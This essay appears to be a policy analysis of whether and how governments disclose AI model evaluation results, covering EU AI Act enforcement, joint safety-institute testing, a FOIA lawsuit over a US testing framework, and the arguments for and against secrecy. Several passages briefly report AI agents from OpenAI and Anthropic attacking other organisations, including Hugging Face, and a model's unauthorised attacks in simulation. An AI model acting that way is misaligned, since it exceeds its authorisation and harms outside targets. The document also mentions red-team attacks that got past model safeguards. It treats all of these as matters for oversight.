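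A critic writing for Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argued that Article 78 favours companies because regulators have to meet a very high standard before they disclose anything, while a company can often obstruct them simply by asserting that information is confidential. The 2026 regulation partly addresses this complaint by requiring companies to substantiate their claims when officials ask. But the new procedure applies to formal proceedings, and the regulation has no equivalent steps for disclosing what the AI Office finds when it evaluates a model without opening proceedings.

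### What they must or may publish

The implementing regulation does not require the Commission to publish evaluation findings or fines. By contrast, the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, requires the Commission to publish its main enforcement decisions, including the companies' names and any penalties. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used to train their models, but this provides little information about how dangerous a model is.

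The Commission will probably announce any large fine anyway, as it does in competition cases. The regulation also seems to anticipate publication, because officials can ask a company to mark the business secrets in a Commission decision, which would serve little purpose if no one else were going to read the decision.

If the AI Office tested a company's system for detecting misuse and found that it missed a third of simulated attacks, officials could probably announce that they had tested the system and found it inadequate. The company might claim that the one-third figure was confidential, and it would certainly object to a description of the attacks that got through. The public could then get a conclusion without numbers, as it often does from a system card, although here the AI Office would have written the conclusion.

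The case might also end without a finding. If a developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the developer's promises binding and declare no further grounds for action. That could be the quickest way to make a model safer, but outsiders would need to see the promises to check whether the developer had kept them.

### What the Commission has used so far

The AI Office started with private talks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says the Commission prefers these "technical compliance dialogues" and holds its formal powers in reserve. The office has limited staff for anything more ambitious. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 employees work on AI safety.

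The AI Office's first formal step was to send requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably right, because his firm represents developers and 29 August was a Saturday. One set of requests covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

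The Commission didn't name the recipients. In October Euronews identified them as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had attacked other organisations during tests that summer. Euronews reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had found the documents insufficient.

On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. Three days later Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, named the two companies when she spoke to four journalists in Lisbon. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, she wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices afterwards.

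Developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and Virkkunen said they had done so. She also admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported. Press coverage had therefore filled some gaps in the confidential reports, which is one of the better practical arguments for publishing more.

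| Power | Known use by early December 2026 | What the public has learned |
|---|---|---|
| Private dialogue | Regular since August 2025 | That the talks took place |
| Request for information | August and November 2026 | The subjects, and two companies' names |
| Evaluation of a model | None reported | Nothing |
| Request to restrict or recall a model | None reported | Nothing |
| Fine | None reported | Nothing |

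Four months is a short time, and the AI Office was still analysing the companies' first replies in November, so the lack of an evaluation doesn't show that officials are reluctant to order one. Nobody yet knows how they would publish the result.

### Joint tests by several institutes

Institutes in other countries mostly work by agreement, as UK AISI and CAISI do. In April 2024 the British and American governments signed a memorandum with plans to test at least one publicly available model together and explore staff exchanges. That autumn they jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release. Britain also has agreements with Germany and Australia, so a single finding could be subject to promises made in several countries.

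In November 2024, nine governments and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which later became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its first joint exercise tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, command of several languages, and whether it invented facts when summarising a text.

Singapore's institute led the next exercise, which tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Researchers translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as violent crime and privacy, and both people and AI models graded the answers. The safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English. Few institutes could have done this alone, because testing a model well in each language requires people who speak it.

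In July 2025 the network published a report on its third exercise, which tested AI agents. Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of personal information, and UK AISI led the tests for hacking. The participants used public benchmarks and both open and closed models, but focused on how to run such tests rather than on how well each model did. That made the report easier to publish, since ten institutes can agree on a lesson about method without first agreeing on which company to criticize.

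Some institutes publish little except this kind of work. Japan's has issued guides on what to evaluate and how to run red-teaming exercises. Singapore's, more unusually, examines products that companies have built with AI as well as the underlying models. In a 2025 pilot, it paired 17 organisations that use generative AI with 16 testing firms, then published the lessons. A hospital or bank that volunteers for such a study agrees to some publicity from the start. Organisations whose products have serious problems might not volunteer, so the published cases are probably better than average.

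### The strictest partner

Sharing a finding gives more people a say over whether to publish it. Suppose UK AISI, CAISI and Singapore's institute test an unreleased model together. UK AISI wants to publish on release day, Singapore's institute wants the developer's approval first, and a White House official tells CAISI to wait. A joint report can't come out until the last approval arrives, and it can contain only what all three institutes accept.

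Intelligence agencies have a formal rule that whoever supplies information decides who else may see it. No published agreement between the AI institutes appears to contain such a rule, but ordinary confidentiality promises could have the same effect. If a developer gave CAISI a model under an agreement that forbids publication, CAISI couldn't properly let UK AISI publish the details instead.

The record fits this explanation fairly well. Most joint reports have covered open-weight models or lessons about method, where no partner held a developer's secrets. But convenience would produce much the same pattern, because open-weight models are also the easiest to test in several countries. The 2024 reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 show that two governments can publish on a closed model when the developer and both institutes are willing.

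A partner with strict publication rules has less power over work that others did independently. If UK AISI wrote its own tasks and had its own model access, it could drop the joint report and publish its part under its own name. Partners who care about publication should therefore agree before testing which results belong to whom, and keep them in separate files. Otherwise, a cautious government could block a partner's findings by contributing a few test questions.

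The Commission belongs to the international network, but it could become especially strict about what it shares, because it has a duty to keep secret the information it obtains by compulsion. It would probably need a clear legal basis to pass trade secrets to the British or Singaporean institutes. It could share its general methods much more easily.

### What compulsory access changes

A developer that sells its model in the EU can't end an evaluation because it objects to the questions. It could keep the model out of Europe, but it would lose customers, whereas refusing UK AISI brings little more than some bad press. Compulsory evaluation should also make the choice of models fairer, because an institute that depends on volunteers may learn most about the most cooperative companies, while the European Commission can start with the least cooperative one.

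The Commission's powers of compulsion could slow publication, however. UK AISI published its findings on GPT-6 Astra's behaviour 25 days after the model came out. A Commission finding might become evidence in a case worth hundreds of millions of euros. Before any fine, the developer gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, and its outside lawyers can inspect the file. Officials will have good reason to say little until the case is over, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

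The Commission could avoid much of this delay by promising to publish a short summary of every evaluation within, say, three months, without waiting to decide on a fine. The summary could name the model, the risk and the general conclusion, and leave the disputed details for later. If a model threatens serious harm, officials can already order its developer to keep it off the market before opening proceedings. Customers would notice immediately, and the Commission would face heavy pressure to explain its findings.

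## What outsiders can force into the open, and the case for secrecy

When officials decide not to publish a finding, outsiders may still learn of it by filing a freedom-of-information request, persuading a legislator to ask, waiting for an audit, or hearing from someone on the staff. In 2026, people who spoke to reporters, mostly anonymously, revealed far more about withheld American work than any formal request did.

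### The US Freedom of Information Act

Anyone can request records from a US federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and the agency normally has 20 working days to respond. Congress wrote nine exemptions into the Act. Four matter most for AI testing:

- Exemption 1 covers properly classified information.
- Exemption 3 covers information that another law keeps secret.
- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential business information that the government got from someone else.
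- Exemption 5 covers internal advice, drafts and legal advice.

Even when a FOIA exemption applies, the agency must release any part of the record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt material, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in one case. A judge can order the release and can read the disputed record in private first.

Nobody seems to have tested in court whether CAISI could withhold its scores under Exemption 4. The exemption may not apply, because CAISI produces the scores itself instead of getting them from the developer. In 2010 a federal appeals court used similar reasoning to reject the Federal Reserve's use of the exemption for records of its own emergency loans. A developer could argue that a score reveals something about the secret model it lent to CAISI.

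Agencies are often very slow to answer FOIA requests. The Freedom of the Press Foundation reported average waits of about 564 days at the State Department and 1,011 days at US Central Command. It also reported that The Washington Post examined 339 active FOIA lawsuits and found 26 in which agencies blamed staff shortages for missing their deadlines. If an agency took 564 days to release a finding about an AI model, few people would probably still be using that model.

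### The lawsuit over the testing framework

On 3 August 2026, a White House official announced that the framework for reviewing frontier models was complete. Four days later, the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework, and asked which companies were taking part, on what terms, and under what legal authority. It requested expedited processing and sued on 1 September after the agencies had produced nothing.

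Protect Democracy argued in its *Complaint* (2026) that new models went through the secret review every few weeks, so the records it sought could be out of date before an ordinary case ended. It wanted the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture", not the classified benchmark or the threshold for covered models. It asked the judge to require a complete search by 15 September, and the records, with a list justifying anything withheld, by 30 September.

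The two sides reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It isn't clear whether the government promised to release documents or only to search for them and reply. Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories in a joint court filing on 15 September, according to Bot Mutiny, a little-known site that summarised the government's reply. One covered GOLD EAGLE, the White House's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which launched in July.

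On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, answering for all four agencies, withheld every page it had found. Its index described 30 records totalling 60 pages.

| What Protect Democracy wanted | What the government found | Exemptions claimed | How strong the claim looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework | One document, 7 pages | 1, 3 and 5 | Uncertain |
| Records of legal authority | A draft executive order of 24 May, 7 pages | 5 | Strong, because the exemption exists to protect drafts and legal advice |
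| Documents naming the trusted partners | 28 emails and letters, 46 pages | 1, 3 and 4 | Fairly strong for customers' names, weaker for the rest of each message |
| Terms for joining GOLD EAGLE | No record listed | None | Not applicable |

The government's best argument for withholding the framework itself is probably that it is classified. Under the D.C. Circuit's (2025) test, an authorised official must have determined that disclosure could damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. The letter claimed "grave damage", but the standard in the order on classified information is "serious" damage for Secret and "exceptionally grave" damage for Top Secret. Judges usually defer to agencies on national security, but in September 2025 a judge criticised the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for offering "little more than boilerplate language" to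 justify similar claims, according to a Justice Department case summary.

The Exemption 3 claim looks weaker. The government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government, but here the government wrote the document and showed it to companies. Officials may have had a tactical reason to cite the Act. According to FOIA Advisor, a website that tracks these cases, one court took the view that agencies needn't separate out the harmless parts of records properly withheld under Exemption 3. If the judge in this case agreed, a successful Exemption 3 claim could keep all seven pages secret.

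Exemption 5 is also difficult to apply to a finished framework. The Supreme Court held in 1975 that agencies can't use it to withhold the rules they actually apply. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and submitted edits, according to Politico's reporting in Fortune (2026), so it's hard to describe the document as internal. The government could still claim the presidential communications privilege, which can cover final documents.

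No court appears to have ruled on the refusal. The judge could read the seven pages in private, which would settle much of the dispute quickly. The office that refused the request could also reconsider under a new leader. Its head, Sean Cairncross, is leaving, and Kirsten Davies of the Defense Department will succeed him, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*.

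So far the lawsuit has produced an index and a set of legal grounds, more than the White House gave reporters. The answer took 84 days, which is fast for FOIA.

On 9 September the Center for Democracy and Technology and 27 other organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, wrote to Trump asking him to release the framework's standards, requirements and structure. In the letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) posted online, they accepted that he might need to withhold parts of the framework, but argued that showing it only to the largest companies could help those companies entrench themselves. The letter has not led to the framework's release.

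### The British Act

UK AISI falls under the Freedom of Information Act 2000 because it is part of DSIT. Parliament exempted another research body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, but has not exempted the institute. Departments have 20 working days to answer requests, and a requester can appeal to the Information Commissioner and then to a tribunal.

The Act's exemption for confidence protects information that a department obtained from someone else, if releasing it would be a breach of confidence for which the other party could sue. A developer's description of its filter clearly qualifies. The institute's own test score may not, for the same reason that CAISI's scores may fall outside Exemption 4.

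DSIT could instead claim that releasing a score would harm the developer's commercial interests, or the institute's research if the institute still planned to publish. Officials must weigh either harm against the public interest in disclosure, as they must when they claim that secrecy is necessary for national security. But they don't have to weigh the public interest if the information came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, or relates to it. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, so the institute's files on tests that the NCSC helped with are probably the hardest to obtain.

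In 2025 *New Scientist* used the Freedom of Information Act to get the ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, from DSIT. But no British request for UK AISI's withheld test results seems to have led to a published ruling.

A useful first request would be for a list of the publicly available models that the institute tested before release. Kanishka Narayan refused to give MPs similar information in January 2026. An MP who is refused can only ask again, but someone refused under the Act can appeal to an independent official who has the power to see the withheld information.

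### Questions and letters from legislators

On 3 August 2026 five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, wrote to senior officials about limits on access to advanced models. They asked for the process and standards behind those limits (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026). They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, "with a classified annex if necessary".

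The request for an annex was sensible because it meant that secrecy was no longer an excuse for not answering. The senators' main argument was commercial. According to MeriTalk, they warned that customers might switch to Chinese models if they couldn't predict when the government would cut off an American one. No answer appears to be public.

Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal then asked the Treasury about the secret testing on 28 September, and wrote again to several officials in early October, as Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*. The fullest account is in Chinese, in 李's *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策*. The senators asked for earlier drafts, records of contacts with companies, and a 31-question survey that the National Cyber Director's office had reportedly sent to the industry. They also asked what the tests measure and what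 happens when a model fails, and set a deadline of 19 October.

The senators had learned of a May draft from press reports, which they cited. The draft would have required a 60-day government evaluation followed by 75 days of restricted use, and would have let officials block a model. After company executives objected, the government made the process voluntary and narrowed it.

Republicans have asked questions too. In August, Senator Jim Banks wrote to the treasury secretary about federal oversight of unreleased models (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026). The Associated Press reported that members of Congress also began asking that month why CAISI had stopped publishing reports on AI systems.

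Officials can ignore a letter more easily than a subpoena. Democrats will gain subpoena power when they take control of both houses of Congress on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). The White House could still fight a subpoena in court, and a committee that received classified findings couldn't simply publish them.

In Britain, Parliament has obtained minor details, such as the fact that UK AISI had early access to Mythos and Fable. Parliamentary questions work best when an honest answer makes the government look good.

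### Auditors and inspectors

GAO has produced more than the letters because it could test the four chatbots itself and publish its main findings without asking CAISI. It also has a legal right to see most agency records, so Congress could ask it to compare CAISI's unpublished assessments with the published ones.

The Commerce Department's inspector general could also investigate whether officials had a genuine security reason for the June halt. But the president can remove inspectors general, and Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. The UK's National Audit Office can examine whether a department spends money well, but not the merits of ministers' policies. It doesn't appear to have examined how UK AISI decides what to publish.

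### Disclosures by staff

Most of what the public knows about the Arlington report, the June halt and the delayed DeepSeek results came from people who had worked on or near them.

A 2012 US law protects federal employees who disclose "censorship related to research, analysis, or technical information", which could describe the suppression of a CAISI report. But it applies only if the employee reasonably believes that the censorship breaks the law, amounts to serious mismanagement or abuse, or creates a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The law may not protect an employee who believes only that the public would benefit from reading the report.

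The protection also depends on whom an employee tells. It doesn't cover giving the press classified information or anything else a statute specifically forbids releasing, which probably includes a developer's trade secrets. Telling an inspector general is much safer. Contractors' staff at the national laboratories have separate protection under Energy Department rules. In Britain, employment law protects some disclosures about dangers to health or safety, but not if making the disclosure is a crime. The Official Secrets Act has no public-interest defence.

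None of the known disclosures about CAISI seems to have come through these formal channels. The former officials who spoke to AP still asked for anonymity, and company researchers may not feel much safer. In October, three researchers said OpenAI had fired them, and they posted that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work", according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026).

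### The arguments for publication

People often argue that taxpayers should see the results of tests they pay for. This argument supports publishing by default and making officials explain exceptions, but it doesn't justify publishing everything, since taxpayers also pay for intelligence they will never see. It is more persuasive when the government has already shown its work to private companies, as it did with the framework.

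A better argument is that testers make mistakes, and outsiders can find those mistakes only if they know how the tests worked. Readers could notice the mismatch between CAISI's two exploit-writing scores for GLM-5.2 because both reports were public. Protect Democracy cited the aftermath of the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. By 26 August, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report, and the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research had published an independent analysis of about 1,300 agent transcripts.

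The case is good evidence that openness can be quick, but the public didn't need all 1,300 transcripts. Having independent researchers read them and explain their findings in detail was enough. Governments could allow the same kind of check on their tests without publishing everything.

The argument that publication warns users depends on whether the people at risk can act on the warning. It is strong for hacking results that come with advice and weak for warnings about pathogens. If users of GPT-6 Astra had known at its launch about its unauthorised attacks in simulation, they could have restricted what the model was allowed to do.

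Openness may not build trust, at least at first, although people also argue for it on that ground. UK AISI's account of its July accident probably made some readers doubt the institute's competence, but it also gave them reason to believe its later reports. The White House's assurance about cryptography may have been correct, but the public can't check it. Openness matters because it lets people base their trust on evidence, even if they end up trusting the government less.

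### The arguments for secrecy

According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*, the White House's public defence is that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that unclassified documents needn't be broadcast to everyone. Keeping parts secret is reasonable, but Protect Democracy never asked for the classified parts. The remark about broadcasting gets FOIA backwards, because an agency needs an exemption to refuse a request for an unclassified record.

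A stronger argument for secrecy is that publishing a report could help attackers. A report should count as too dangerous to publish only if it contains something attackers lack and can use, and helps them more than it helps defenders. GAO's working prompts meet this test. A hacking score usually doesn't, since it shows that a model is capable but not how to misuse it. CAISI evidently agreed in July, when it published scores for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Most of the framework wouldn't help attackers either. A detailed passage on how companies store their models might help a thief, but officials could remove it.

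Officials also worry that a test stops working once developers know it. There is some evidence for this, since DeepSeek V4 Pro did better on the tests its developer chose than on CAISI's partly private set. That isn't proof, because DeepSeek may have chosen tests that suited its model without training on the answers. Either way, the worry justifies keeping the questions secret, but not the dates, methods or results.

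Institutes that depend on voluntary access have a further reason for caution, because companies could withdraw it after a harsh report, but the evidence that they do so is still weak. Two months after UK AISI published unflattering findings on GPT-6 Astra, it published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards off, which presumably required OpenAI's cooperation. Companies may still punish an institute quietly, by giving it less testing time or a weaker version of a model, which outsiders would struggle to detect.

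Secrecy plausibly preserves a government's head start on new hacking abilities while a model is unreleased. This argument is much weaker once the model is on sale, because rival governments can test it themselves. The five senators' letter suggests that secrecy can also reduce national advantage, if foreign customers choose Chinese models because they can't see the American rules.

These arguments justify withholding particular information for particular periods, but not hiding the general rules for reviewing models or the existence of a test of a model already on sale.

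### Options between full publication and silence

CAISI's tests of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 show how much a partial disclosure could reveal. The Amazon researchers' report on the model's safeguards had led to the export order of 12 June. The public knows only from Anthropic that CAISI judged the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

| Design | What the public would have learned | What would have stayed secret |
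|---|---|---|
| Publish the criteria but not the questions | How many testers, hours and attempts a safeguard must withstand before CAISI calls it strong | Whether Fable 5 met the standard |
| Keep a register of tests | That CAISI had tested both sets of safeguards, when, and why it was withholding the results | The results |
| Publish a severity rating | How serious CAISI thought Amazon's technique was, perhaps within days | The technique and the evidence |
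| Release the report after a delay | Most of the report, by about 10 September if the delay were 90 days from the export order | Working attack prompts |
| Appoint a cleared outside reviewer | Whether an independent expert who had seen the evidence agreed with CAISI | The evidence itself |

A severity rating would have been the most useful information in June, because the dispute was about how dangerous the technique was. A low rating would have made the export order hard to defend, and a high one would have undermined Anthropic's complaint that the government had overreacted. But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Its staff would have been under pressure to support the department, and readers would have had good reason to wonder whether that had affected the rating.

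An outside reviewer would have been more credible. The reviewer would need a security clearance for some tests, a promise from the developer to share its secrets, and a job that neither side could end over an unwelcome conclusion. METR's work with companies is a partial model, but few people have the expertise, and many of them have worked for a developer. The White House accord of September won't fill this gap. According to CNA, the auditors that the accord's signatories agreed to hire will monitor the companies' models and have no stated role in checking the government's tests.

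The delayed report would have contained the most information but arrived too late for the June dispute. By 10 September Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1. Delayed reports are more useful for questions that outlast a single model, such as whether CAISI's methods are sound or its confident judgments prove right.

Published criteria would have revealed the least about Fable 5. They would have let outsiders ask whether "extraordinarily strong" meant that the safeguard had survived ten attempts or ten thousand. But a developer might build its safeguards to survive exactly the published number of attempts. CAISI could reduce this problem by publishing a minimum and sometimes testing for longer.

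The register would cost the least and probably be the hardest for officials to misuse. Officials would decide once what each entry must contain, and staff would fill one in after every test. During the June halt, a register on CAISI's website would have shown new tests without reports, and visitors could have asked for those reports by name.
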